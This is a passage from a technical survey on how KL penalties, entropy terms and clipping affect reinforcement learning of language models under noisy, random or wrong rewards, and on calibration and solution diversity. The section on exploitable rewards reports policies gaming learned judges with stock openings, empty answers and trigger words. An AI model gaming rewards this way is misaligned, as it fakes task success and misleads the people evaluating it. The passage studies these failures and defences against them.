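Individual updates are still nonzero, however, so the policy also wanders at random. This random movement grows with the square root of the number of steps, while the movement caused by an auxiliary term's steady push grows in proportion to the number of steps. A push one tenth as large as the per-step noise overtakes the random movement after about 100 steps, and one a hundredth as large needs about 10,000. A short run on random rewards may therefore show little effect from a weak auxiliary term.

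Most noisy rewards still contain some information. If a checker accepts wrong answers at rate $\rho^+$ and rejects right ones at rate $\rho^-$, right answers earn more than wrong ones by an average of

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

When 40% of rewards flip at random, $J$ is 0.2. The reward still favours right answers, but only a fifth as strongly. Auxiliary terms keep their full strength, so they count for five times as much relative to the reward. With a KL penalty the optimum becomes

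$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(J\,r(y)/\beta\big)$$

which is the optimum for an accurate reward and a penalty of $\beta/J$. In the earlier example, with a reference that is right 10% of the time and $\beta = 0.2$, the flips cut the optimal policy's accuracy from 94% to 23%. More training doesn't help, because 23% is the optimum. An entropy bonus suffers in the same way. In the earlier example with one good token among 100,000 and a weight of 0.05, the good token's share would fall from 99.98% to 0.05%. A developer who expects noisy rewards therefore has a reason to use smaller auxiliary weights.

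The experiments only partly support this. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% without noise. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, where $J$ is 0.4 and learning should only have slowed down. In another study, reversing all the rewards in up to 15% of groups lowered scores by less than 2 points, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

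GRPO's normalisation could explain that last difference. Reversing the rewards for all 16 correct answers in a group leaves those rewards equal, so the mistake has no effect. Reversing only one reward gives that answer an advantage of −3.87, as a tiny NLL penalty did earlier. If each reward independently has a 10% chance of being reversed, the chance of at least one reversal among 16 answers is 81%.

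### How clipping adds a bias

The zero average holds for the plain policy gradient, but GRPO also clips. The software usually makes several updates on each batch, so the ratio between a token's current and original probability moves away from 1. Above the upper limit, clipping removes the gradient from answers with a positive advantage and keeps it for those with a negative one. Below the lower limit, it does the opposite. With limits of 0.8 and 1.2 and random rewards in groups of 16, the average result is as follows:

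- Between the limits, positive and negative advantages cancel.
- Above 1.2, only negative advantages remain. They contribute −0.48 on average and push the token's probability down.
- Below 0.8, only positive advantages remain. They contribute +0.48 on average and push the probability up.

These pushes would roughly balance if every token could reach both limits, but a token with a probability above 83% can't reach the upper one. For example, a token at 90% would have to rise to 108%, though it can fall to its lower limit of 72%. Clipping can therefore push such tokens up but never down. A token at 2% can reach both limits, at 1.6% and 2.4%.

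On average, clipping moves probability towards tokens that the policy already strongly favours. This mildly sharpens the policy, even though the objective contains no confidence reward. With only one update per batch, the ratio stays at 1 and the bias disappears.

### Qwen models and spurious rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that training with a random reward raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, from 49.4%, even though such a reward carries no information about mathematics. They trained the model with GRPO for 300 steps on DeepScaleR, a collection of competition problems, and changed only the reward.

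| Reward | What earns 1 | Gain on MATH-500, points |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers | The right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The starting model's most common answer among 64 samples | 27.1 |
| Wrong labels | The most common answer, on questions where it is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

Changing the probability of a random reward to 0.1%, 30% or 70% gave similar gains at different speeds. On the 2024 AIME, wrong labels and random rewards each added 10.2 points, while rewards based on known answers added 15.3. On the 2025 AIME, which was written after the models' training data ended, rewards not based on known answers changed scores by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

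The result also depended heavily on the model family. Both general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one. The OLMo2 models gained substantially only from rewards based on known answers, and Llama models mostly stayed level or got worse with the spurious rewards. Shao and colleagues warned that researchers who test a new reward only on Qwen models may see large gains from a signal with no useful content.

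Even before this training, Qwen2.5-Math often wrote Python code while solving a problem, although it couldn't run the code. It got 60.9% of its answers with code right, compared with 28.0% of those without it. During training, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90%, even with spurious rewards.

More frequent use of code explains only part of the gain from random rewards. When 65% of answers use code, the two accuracies average to 49.4%, which is the starting score. If every answer used code and both accuracies stayed the same, the score would be 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points. The remaining 10 or so points must come from better answers within each group. Learning to finish answers or format them properly could account for some of that improvement.

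The reported starting score may also be too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several reinforcement-learning papers, including this one, with those from official releases and standardised evaluations. They argue that training should at least beat the same model with a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no training. Shao and colleagues themselves found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B is very sensitive to prompts, and that even an irrelevant one can sometimes greatly raise its initial score.

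The gain may also come from memorised solutions, which were already a concern with entropy minimisation. Gupta and Joshi cite a test that gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly completed 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

### The dispute over clipping

The first version of *Spurious Rewards* did not determine what caused the gains. In the February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute them to clipping bias, which amplifies habits from pretraining such as writing code. The training had no KL penalty, so clipping was the obvious remaining source of systematic change in the model.

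Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, turned clipping off to test whether clipping bias was the main cause of the gains from random rewards. They trained the same model on the same data with coin-flip rewards, a group size of 16 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. With clipping, entropy fell throughout training and accuracy sometimes declined. Without clipping, entropy rose and accuracy often improved, which is evidence against clipping bias as the main cause.

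Chen and colleagues also calculated that the bias from clipping was too small to matter, but their calculation doesn't rule it out. Clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens, and they proved that the unclipped part of the objective was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. However, the unclipped part is noise that averages out over many steps, while the correction could keep pushing in one direction. If it did, it would overtake the noise after about 17², or roughly 290, steps, and the runs in *Spurious Rewards* lasted 300. The true number of steps could be much larger, because the factor of 17 is a lower bound. The runs without clipping are stronger evidence against clipping bias than this calculation.

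The covariance account rules out entropy drift under random rewards only to first order in the step size, so it is consistent with the rise in entropy without clipping. Chen and colleagues show that, for a choice between two tokens, random updates lower entropy on average if the likelier token has a probability below about 82% and raise it if the probability is higher. By their measure of this effect, entropy should rise on 358 of 500 training questions.

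Clipping also keeps training stable. Without clipping, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training with random rewards. Around step 150, its gradients exploded and its accuracy dropped sharply. With clipping, it also improved and did not collapse. The 32-billion-parameter QwQ model improved early in training on past AIME problems. Those problems were much harder for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose performance fluctuated with little improvement over 20 passes through the data.

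Chen and colleagues conclude from these results that random rewards help strong models on problems that suit them, and that neither higher nor lower entropy causes the improvement. The low-entropy runs that failed to improve are another reason to be cautious about minimising entropy directly.

Their explanation for why strong models benefit is less convincing. They define the damage from random rewards as the advantage that right answers lose compared with an accurate reward. With $n_c$ right answers in a group of $G$, its average is

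$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = \frac{n_c(G - n_c)}{G}$$

For a group of 16, the damage is 4 when eight answers are right and 1.75 when either two or fourteen are right, so a small value does not distinguish a strong model from a weak one. The same formula gives the total advantage that right answers would receive from an accurate reward, so random rewards remove the whole learning signal on average. The damage is small only when an accurate reward would also have given little signal. This may explain why strong models fluctuate less, but it does not explain why their accuracy would rise.

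It is also unclear whether the results extend beyond memorised problems. Chen and colleagues say that the distilled Llama's base and teacher models both show signs of having seen MATH-500, but elsewhere they say that no one has reported contamination for the Llama family. The distilled model was also trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, so it is a poor substitute for the ordinary Llama models that failed to improve in *Spurious Rewards*.

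In *Heuristics Considered Harmful* (2025), Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that random rewards left accuracy unchanged if the algorithm followed the true policy gradient. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RLOO and REBEL, which lack GRPO's clipping and normalisation, and only accurate rewards changed its performance. They attribute the unexpected changes under PPO and GRPO to clipping and normalisation. That agrees with the derivation above, but Chen and colleagues point out that Oertell and colleagues also used a learning rate one fifth as high, half the batch size, a different training set and answers of at most 1,024 tokens. Because a lower learning rate makes each step smaller, a random walk would also have moved the model less.

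### Wrong labels

A wrong label is worse than random noise in the reward because it consistently rewards a wrong answer. Suppose a policy gives the right answer 40% of the time, one common wrong answer 30% of the time and other wrong answers the remaining 30%. If 40% of rewards flip at random, right answers still earn more on average, 0.6 compared with 0.4 for wrong ones. If the answer key contains the common wrong answer, that answer always earns 1 and the right answer always earns 0.

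Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that earlier studies underestimated this damage because many of their "wrong" labels were right. They started from the wrong labels in *Spurious Rewards*, which were answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had generated. In a random sample of 20, eight were correct. They then cleaned the whole set:

1. GPT-5 Pro listed all the valid answers to each problem, since the original key often contained only one.
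2. A symbolic checker compared each supposedly wrong label with the list.
3. GPT-5 looked for matches that the checker had missed because of formatting.
4. Zhu and Kang checked 100 labels by hand, improved the instructions to GPT-5 and repeated the process. In the last sample they found no errors, which puts the true error rate below 3% with 95% confidence.

Removing 16.4% of the labels left 12,769 problems with wrong labels. Training on these gave accuracy 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC than training on correct labels. It did no better than rewarding the format alone. Averaged over the benchmarks, the drop in accuracy grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 points with 100%.

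The policy earned a 149% higher average reward on the wrong labels than on correct ones. The wrong labels were the model's own mistakes, so it already gave those answers often. Its entropy was 9% lower on average than with correct labels, which fits the covariance account, in which entropy falls when rewards go to answers that are already likely. Zhu and Kang describe a loop in which the policy receives rewards for its own errors, becomes more certain of them and stops looking for alternatives. But a 9% difference is small for the loop they describe, and it doesn't show that lower entropy caused the loss of accuracy. A developer who monitored only reward and entropy could mistake this run for a successful one.

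Removing the correct labels probably doesn't explain the whole conflict with earlier results. In *Spurious Rewards*, training on wrong labels lowered performance by 5 points compared with training on known answers. Zhu and Kang found a loss of 9 points. Their results suggest that replacing 16.4% of correct labels with wrong ones should lower performance by about 1.5 points, if the loss grows linearly. They also used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, ten times the rate that Chen and colleagues took from *Spurious Rewards*, and a batch size of 64 instead of 128. Either change could make wrong labels more harmful.

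The conflict with studies of random flips is easier to resolve, because those studies tested a weaker signal that still pointed in the right direction. Zhu and Kang object that real checkers are usually deterministic and so make the same mistake each time. Gupta and Joshi agree that the two findings concern different kinds of noise and do not contradict each other.

The least informative labels lowered accuracy the most. When Zhu and Kang used a random whole number between 1 and 1,000 as each answer, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. Few answers match such a label, and a single match in a group of 16 gets an advantage of +3.87, so the policy learned from rare, large and meaningless updates. Random rewards can therefore seriously harm even a Qwen2.5-Math model, depending on the learning rate and how the randomness enters the reward.

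The problem also occurs with human errors. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions with database queries, and corrected the 372 that contained mistakes. Across five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters, training on the original examples gave 5.7 to 12.1 points lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

### Changing the term while the noise stays fixed

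No auxiliary term can distinguish a wrong label from a correct one. In the example above, raising the weight of the KL penalty from 0.2 to 1 leaves the right answer with 26% of the probability instead of 1% when the label is wrong. But it also leaves the right answer with only 64% instead of 99% when the label is correct. An entropy bonus has a similar effect. It can keep some probability on the right answer, so that later training with better labels could recover it, but the labelled answer still receives the highest reward.

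The direct way to compare the terms is to hold the noise fixed and change only the weight of one term. The experiments in this section come close to this but don't quite do it. Chen and colleagues kept the random reward and removed clipping, which changed whether entropy rose or fell, but the accuracy of individual runs varied so much that entropy predicted it poorly.

Zhu and Kang trained with 50% of the labels wrong and compared GRPO with five modified algorithms. Two of these, DAPO and TIS, used clip-higher, which usually keeps entropy up. Another, PGFC, corrects the gradient using the label error rates, and they gave it the true rates. No algorithm beat GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained with correct labels. Clip-higher was combined with other changes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of entropy, but the results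 suggest that more exploration is unlikely to make up for bad labels.

In one study of randomly flipped rewards, covered in Gupta and Joshi's survey, training used a KL penalty but no clipping, and the noise lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. In a short test, restoring clipping raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points. Clipping may help because it limits the effect of any one mistaken reward.

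The most relevant method in the survey is a two-stage entropy approach for models that handle images and text. It encourages exploration early in training and exploitation later. That order makes sense when labels are wrong, since a model that became certain early would lock in its first guesses. Gupta and Joshi report that researchers tested the method against random label corruption, that it adds settings to tune, and that its tolerance for noise varied widely between base models.

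### Rewards the policy can exploit

A learned judge can give the policy an easier way to earn reward than solving the problem. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that tended to accept generic openings to an answer. After training, 94% of the policy's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, on mathematics problems, training collapsed for five of ten random seeds, mostly because the judge accepted empty answers. The policy settled on those within about 170 steps.

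The effect of a faulty checker depends on whether the policy can find a pattern in the checker's errors and exploit it. In an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi summarise, the checker for simple arithmetic tasks also rewarded any wrong answer that contained a certain word. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker. When it was "Certainly" at the start of the answer, accuracy stopped improving at 64.3%. When the checker rewarded these wrong answers only half the time, the policy didn't exploit the pattern.

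A KL penalty discourages such a pattern in proportion to how unlikely it is under the reference. For a policy that always writes the same text $y$, the divergence is exactly

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = -\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

If the reference model produces a given empty or stock answer once in 10,000 attempts, a model that always produces it has a KL divergence of 9.2 nats from the reference. The KL penalty lowers the reward by 0.37 at *DeepSeekMath*'s weight of 0.04 and by less than 0.01 at *DeepSeek-R1*'s weight of 0.001.

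Whether the exploit wins depends on how well the policy can do honestly. Suppose honest attempts succeed at a rate $p$ that the policy can't improve, the exploit always succeeds, and the reference uses it with probability $\varepsilon$. At the optimum, the odds of using the exploit are

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\,\exp\!\big((1-p)/\beta\big)$$

The table gives the exploit's share of answers for $\varepsilon$ = 1 in 10,000.

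| KL weight | Honest success 40% | Honest success 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 3.9% | 0.02% |
| 0.04 | 99.7% | 0.03% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 100% |

These figures ignore GRPO's rescaling of rewards, but they agree with the survey's finding that exploitation succeeds most readily when honest reward is scarce. A KL penalty strong enough to seem like a solution, such as 0.1 or 0.2, can penalize honest improvement more than the exploit, because learning a new way to reason may take dozens of nats over a long answer, while a stock phrase takes only a few. This may partly explain why the penalty raised the learned reward without improving the true one in the human feedback experiments described earlier.

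An entropy bonus can help the policy find an exploit. In a batch of 128 questions with 16 answers each, an exploit that occurs once in 10,000 answers has an 18% chance of appearing at least once. If the bonus makes the exploit ten times as common, the chance is 87%. The bonus would also make the policy slower to settle on the exploit, so its overall effect could be helpful or harmful. Entropy minimisation is more clearly harmful once the exploit has appeared, because a policy that always writes the same phrase has zero entropy and receives the maximum from both the reward and the entropy term.

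Likelihood terms do little against these exploits. "Thought Process:" is ordinary language, so a cap on NLL would not penalise it, and a reward for total log-likelihood favours very short answers. A floor on entropy would take effect when every answer became identical, but not when the exploits were more varied. In one experiment in the survey, policies trained against judges that reason before scoring learned to write answers that also fooled a stronger judge, with a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing benchmark. Gupta and Joshi advise researchers not to rely on entropy as a sign that training is going well, and to track accuracy with a trusted checker alongside the reward.

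A literature search found only seven studies that tested defences against exploitable rewards during reinforcement learning, and none of them used an entropy term or a KL penalty as the defence. Most of the defences repaired or checked the reward. Retraining a judge on phrases known to fool it cut the average number of wrongly accepted answers per run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge. A new search for such phrases still found some that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

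## What the terms do to calibration and diversity

Even with a reliable reward, an auxiliary term can change a policy's confidence without changing its accuracy. Suppose a policy answers yes-or-no questions and always outputs the answer it considers more probable. It assigns that answer a probability of 70% on every question and is right on 70% of them, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. If entropy minimisation then raises the probability to 95% on every question, the answers and accuracy stay the same, but the ECE rises to 25 points. An entropy bonus that instead lowered the probability to 55% would also leave the answers unchanged, but it would make the policy underconfident, with an ECE of 15 points.

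Entropy depends only on the policy's probabilities, not on which answers are right, so neither an entropy bonus nor entropy minimisation optimises calibration directly. An entropy bonus improves calibration when the policy is overconfident and worsens it when the policy is underconfident. Entropy minimisation does the opposite.

### Proper scoring rules

A proper scoring rule compares a confidence $q$ with what happened, and gives the best average score when $q$ equals the true probability $p$ of being right. The Brier score is the squared difference between $q$ and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its average is

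$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last part does not depend on $q$, so the average is lowest at $q = p$. The NLL of the outcome is also a proper scoring rule. The table shows each measure for the example, where accuracy is always 70%.

| Confidence | ECE | Entropy, nats | Brier score | NLL, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| 70% | 0 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
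| 95% | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.93 |

Entropy keeps falling as confidence rises, but the Brier score and NLL are both lowest at 70%, where entropy equals NLL. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) defines a model's entropy as calibrated when it equals the model's NLL on real text. It cites earlier work in which language models' entropy was too high and kept growing as they generated more text. An entropy bonus would push such a model's entropy even higher.

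### Label smoothing, the confidence penalty and GPT-4

Classifiers had this problem before language models did. A large network can fit its training labels almost perfectly, which makes it too confident on new examples. Label smoothing counters this by spreading a small share $\varepsilon$ of each label's probability evenly over all classes. With four classes and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the target for the right class is 92.5% instead of 100%. *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues, 2017) instead subtracts a multiple of the entropy from the loss. This "confidence penalty" is an entropy bonus for supervised training.

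Apart from constants, label smoothing penalises KL($U$ ‖ $\pi$), where $U$ is the uniform distribution, and the confidence penalty penalises the reverse, KL($\pi$ ‖ $U$). Intuitor rewards KL($U$ ‖ $\pi$), known as self-certainty, so it pushes in exactly the opposite direction to label smoothing. Neither label smoothing nor the confidence penalty is a proper scoring rule for the original labels, so the loss can be lowest at a prediction that differs from the true probability. In the four-class example, the best prediction for a class that is right 70% of the time is 65.5%. Both methods help because the networks started out overconfident.

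Pretraining minimises the NLL of human text, which is a proper scoring rule. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the pretrained model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, and that the match was worse after post-training, which included reinforcement learning. A reward for right answers doesn't preserve this match, because a correct answer gets the same reward whether the model guessed or was justifiably certain.

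### Measurements after raising or lowering entropy

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and entropy weights of −0.001, 0, 0.001 and 0.002, where a negative weight rewards low entropy. They compared the average log-probability per token of right and wrong answers. GRPO made both kinds of answer more probable and narrowed the gap between them. The negative weight strengthened both effects, while the positive weights weakened them, and 0.002 worked best.

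This supports the entropy bonus, but it doesn't measure calibration in the usual sense because it doesn't compare confidence with accuracy. The gap between right and wrong answers also tends to shrink as log-probabilities approach their maximum of zero. If log-probabilities rise from −0.4 to −0.2 for right answers and from −0.6 to −0.3 for wrong ones, the gap halves even though confidence separates the two just as well.

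*CARE-RFT* (2026) reports that on Qwen2.5-3B, entropy collapsed under GRPO and ECE was 0.210. With a KL penalty, entropy stayed much higher and ECE was 0.125, but accuracy on MATH was lower. With the paper's own method, entropy fell part of the way and ECE was 0.132. These results don't isolate the effect of entropy, because a KL penalty also keeps the policy close to a reference model that may have been better calibrated.

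Other measurements also show that training on right answers alone makes models more confident even when they are wrong. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) found this under GRPO, measuring confidence as the average probability of an answer's tokens. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, and its average confidence on AIME 2024 rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The part of ECE that comes from overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

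Published ECE figures after pure entropy minimisation are scarce. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), which introduced RENT, acknowledges that overconfidence can make the method "fail catastrophically", but calls the model well calibrated overall because its confidence correlates with accuracy. Correlation isn't enough to show calibration. A model that gives 99% to every right answer and 95% to every wrong one has a perfect correlation, but if it is right 70% of the time, its average confidence is about 28 points too high.

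A related method sometimes improved calibration by rewarding confidence. In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each question and ranked them by the probability gap between the most likely and second most likely tokens within the final answer. They trained a reward model on these rankings and used it with PPO. On ARC Easy, a set of elementary science questions, a small Gemma 2 model's ECE fell from 16.1% to 5.1%, while its accuracy stayed at 97%.

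The model must have been underconfident at first, because overconfidence can't contribute more to ECE than the error rate, which was 3%. At least 13 of the 16 points came from too little confidence, so raising confidence was the right correction in that case. On the GSM8K word problems, the same method changed ECE from 42.9% to 41.9% for a Qwen model and from 12.2% to 12.5% for Gemma. When van Niekerk and colleagues trained on the rankings with DPO instead of PPO, ECE on ARC Easy rose to 18.8%.

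### Rewards that score stated confidence

A developer who wants calibration can reward it directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the policy write a confidence $q$ after its answer, and subtracted the Brier score from the reward for a right answer:

$$R = \mathbb{1}_{\text{right}} - (q - \mathbb{1}_{\text{right}})^2$$

If an answer is right with probability $p$ and the policy states confidence $q$, the average reward is $p^2 - (q-p)^2$. This is highest at $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$, so the policy also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The Brier score alone would not ensure this, since a policy could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero.

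Replacing the Brier score with NLL brings that problem back. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would get an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would get 0. The deliberate error gets a higher average reward whenever the policy's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. This can happen because NLL has no upper limit.

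Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, with some of those paragraphs removed. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy, % | HotpotQA ECE | Other accuracy, % | Other ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
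| The same, with a separate confidence classifier | 63.0 | 0.07 | 53.9 | 0.24 |
| Reward for right answers and Brier score | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |

The ordinary reward's apparent improvement in calibration on HotpotQA comes only from higher accuracy. The trained model's ECE equals its error rate, 0.37, as it would for a model whose stated confidence is always near 100%. On the other datasets, accuracy barely changed and ECE got worse. The Brier term lowered ECE to 0.03 on HotpotQA and to a still large 0.21 on the other datasets.

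Token probabilities were a poor substitute for stated confidence. The average probability of the answer's tokens gave an ECE of 0.36 on HotpotQA, because the reasoning usually determines the answer before the model writes it, and the answer's tokens then get probabilities close to 1. Low entropy at the final answer is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning was sound.

It is disputed whether the Brier term costs accuracy. Damani and colleagues lost 0.9 points on HotpotQA and 0.2 on mathematics. Ma and colleagues found a larger cost on mathematics and blamed a conflict between gradients: to make an overconfident policy less confident, training moves probability away from its confident answers, which are more often right. But their proof treats accuracy as fixed when it differentiates the calibration error. Higher accuracy also narrows the gap between an overconfident policy's average confidence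 $c$ and its accuracy $r$. If calibration error is $(c-r)^2$ and one includes that effect, the inner product of the two gradients, in the metric of their proof, is

$$2(c - r)\big[\mathrm{Var}(R) - \mathrm{Cov}(R, \phi)\big]$$

where $R$ is 1 for a right answer and $\phi$ is the confidence attached to an answer. The covariance can't exceed the variance when confidence lies between 0 and 1, so this is never negative for an overconfident policy. The proof therefore doesn't explain the lost accuracy. Their remedy may still be useful. It applies one reward to the reasoning tokens and another to the confidence tokens, and it cut Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.435 to 0.128 while matching GRPO's accuracy.

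Other attempts have been less successful. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a 437-step run on Qwen3-14B-Instruct with a similar reward. Average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81, though the paper says these runs were only lightly tuned. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests that the cause may be that models state only a few confidence values, and training can reinforce only those they sample. A policy that almost never states low confidence is therefore rarely rewarded for it, so the exploration problem also arises at the token that states the confidence.

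GRPO can also undo the calibration that a proper scoring rule encourages. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models to predict the probability of random yes-or-no outcomes, with log-likelihood as the reward. PPO and RLOO gave well-calibrated models, but GRPO made them highly overconfident because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose an event happens 90% of the time and the policy samples two forecasts, 90% and 95%. Their average rewards are −0.325 and −0.346, so the correct forecast scores higher. But after GRPO's division, the 95% forecast gets +1 when the event happens and −1 when it doesn't, for an average of +0.8. A rare, severe loss counts no more than a frequent, small gain, so training pushes the forecast towards certainty.

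Scoring rules also require known answers, a requirement that confidence rewards were meant to avoid. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) proposes a label-free alternative and compares it with BaseCal, which uses the pretrained model to score the trained model's answers because the pretrained model's probabilities are often better calibrated. Developers can therefore also use a frozen reference model to estimate confidence.

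### Wording, method and final answer

A policy's solutions to a problem can differ in wording, method or final answer, and ordinary entropy combines all three kinds of variety. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (Cao, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses semantic entropy, the measure that EMPO applies to its questions, to isolate variety in the final answers. Semantic entropy is zero if every sample reaches the same answer, even by different methods. When a problem has only one right answer, any variety in final answers means that some of them are wrong.

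Defenders of lower entropy can therefore reply that some of the entropy is lost because training removes errors. Suppose a policy is equally likely to produce any of 16 texts. Eight are wrong, and the other eight use two valid methods with four wordings each. The table shows three ways training could halve the number of texts.

| What training removes | Entropy, nats | Accuracy | Valid methods left |
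|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.77 | 50% | 2 |
| All the wrong texts | 2.08 | 100% | 2 |
| Half the wordings of everything | 2.08 | 50% | 2 |
| One valid method and half the wrong texts | 2.08 | 50% | 1 |

Entropy falls by 0.69 nats each time, so it can't tell the best result from the worst.

### Splitting entropy by outcome

Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, separate these cases. For an answer $Y$ that a checker marks right ($R = 1$) with probability $p$, the entropy over whole answers is exactly

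$$H(Y) = H(R) + p\,H(Y \mid R = 1) + (1-p)\,H(Y \mid R = 0)$$

The parts are uncertainty about whether the answer will be right, variety among right answers, and variety among wrong ones. Yu and colleagues then exclude right answers with invalid reasoning and group the remaining right answers by method $Z$. The effective number of methods is $N = \exp(H(Z))$. If a policy moves from an even split between two methods to 90% and 10%, $N$ falls from 2 to 1.38, or 69% of its earlier value.

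They define solution-mode collapse as a substantial fall in this number, in which training suppresses valid methods that the starting policy used reasonably often. Moving probability from wrong answers to right ones doesn't count as collapse, and neither does settling on one wording. They call a contraction harmful only if the policy also solves fewer problems when given many attempts at each, or does worse on unfamiliar problems.

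A developer could therefore distinguish the removal of errors from the loss of useful variety as follows:

1. Choose a fixed set of questions and sample many answers to each, before and after training.
2. Split the answers into right and wrong, and compute the entropy of each group.
3. Discard right answers with invalid reasoning, group the others by method, and compare the effective number of methods.
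4. Check whether pass@k at large $k$ has changed.

Yu and colleagues did this with 200 questions and assessed validity with a language model that they had checked against human judgements. They trained 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models with six algorithms. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's results in percent. It omits Clip-Cov, whose accuracy fell to nearly zero late in training. EP-GRPO is the group's own earlier method, and GTPO is a GRPO variant that limits the growth of entropy.

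| Training | Average accuracy, five benchmarks | Pass@64, MATH500 | Variety of methods retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5 | 94.8 | 100 |
| GRPO | 31.7 | 93.0 | 89.6 |
| DAPO | 33.4 | 92.6 | 88.8 |
| KL-Cov | 35.7 | 94.0 | 92.3 |
| EP-GRPO | 31.0 | 94.8 | 96.2 |
| GTPO | 31.4 | 89.6 | 85.9 |

High entropy was neither necessary nor sufficient for accuracy. GTPO's entropy fell almost to zero early in training, yet the model scored 71.0% on MATH500, close to GRPO's 71.8%. At the smaller size, Clip-Cov had one of the lowest final entropies and the best average accuracy, 27.8%, while KL-Cov kept more entropy and averaged 23.4%. Wrong answers also had higher token-level entropy than right ones in all 12 models, so preserving entropy overall may partly preserve uncertainty within failed attempts.

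The evidence is weaker for solving problems in many attempts. GTPO, with almost no entropy, had the lowest pass@64 and retained the least variety at both sizes. Among the five trained models in the table, the algorithms rank in the same order by retained variety as by pass@64. This would happen by chance one time in 120, but Yu and colleagues call the association exploratory. They used only one random seed, and the accuracy rankings are noisy because four of the five benchmarks seem to have had only 30 or 40 questions each.

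### One attempt against many

Jin and colleagues compared more ways of controlling entropy on a single model. The table orders some of their runs by final entropy. "Other tasks" are programming and following instructions, neither of which was in the training data.

| Training | Final entropy, nats | Maths, single attempt, % | Maths, pass@64, % | Other tasks, pass@64, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.4 | 68.4 | 55.3 |
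| GRPO, without negative advantages | 0.015 | 42.3 | 67.7 | 52.5 |
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 | 52.5 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0 | 75.8 | 51.8 |
| Entropy bonus, active only below 0.37 nats | 0.309 | 45.4 | 73.8 | 51.1 |
| Clip-higher | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 | 49.3 |
| GRPO, without positive advantages | 0.884 | 42.7 | 73.5 | 44.3 |

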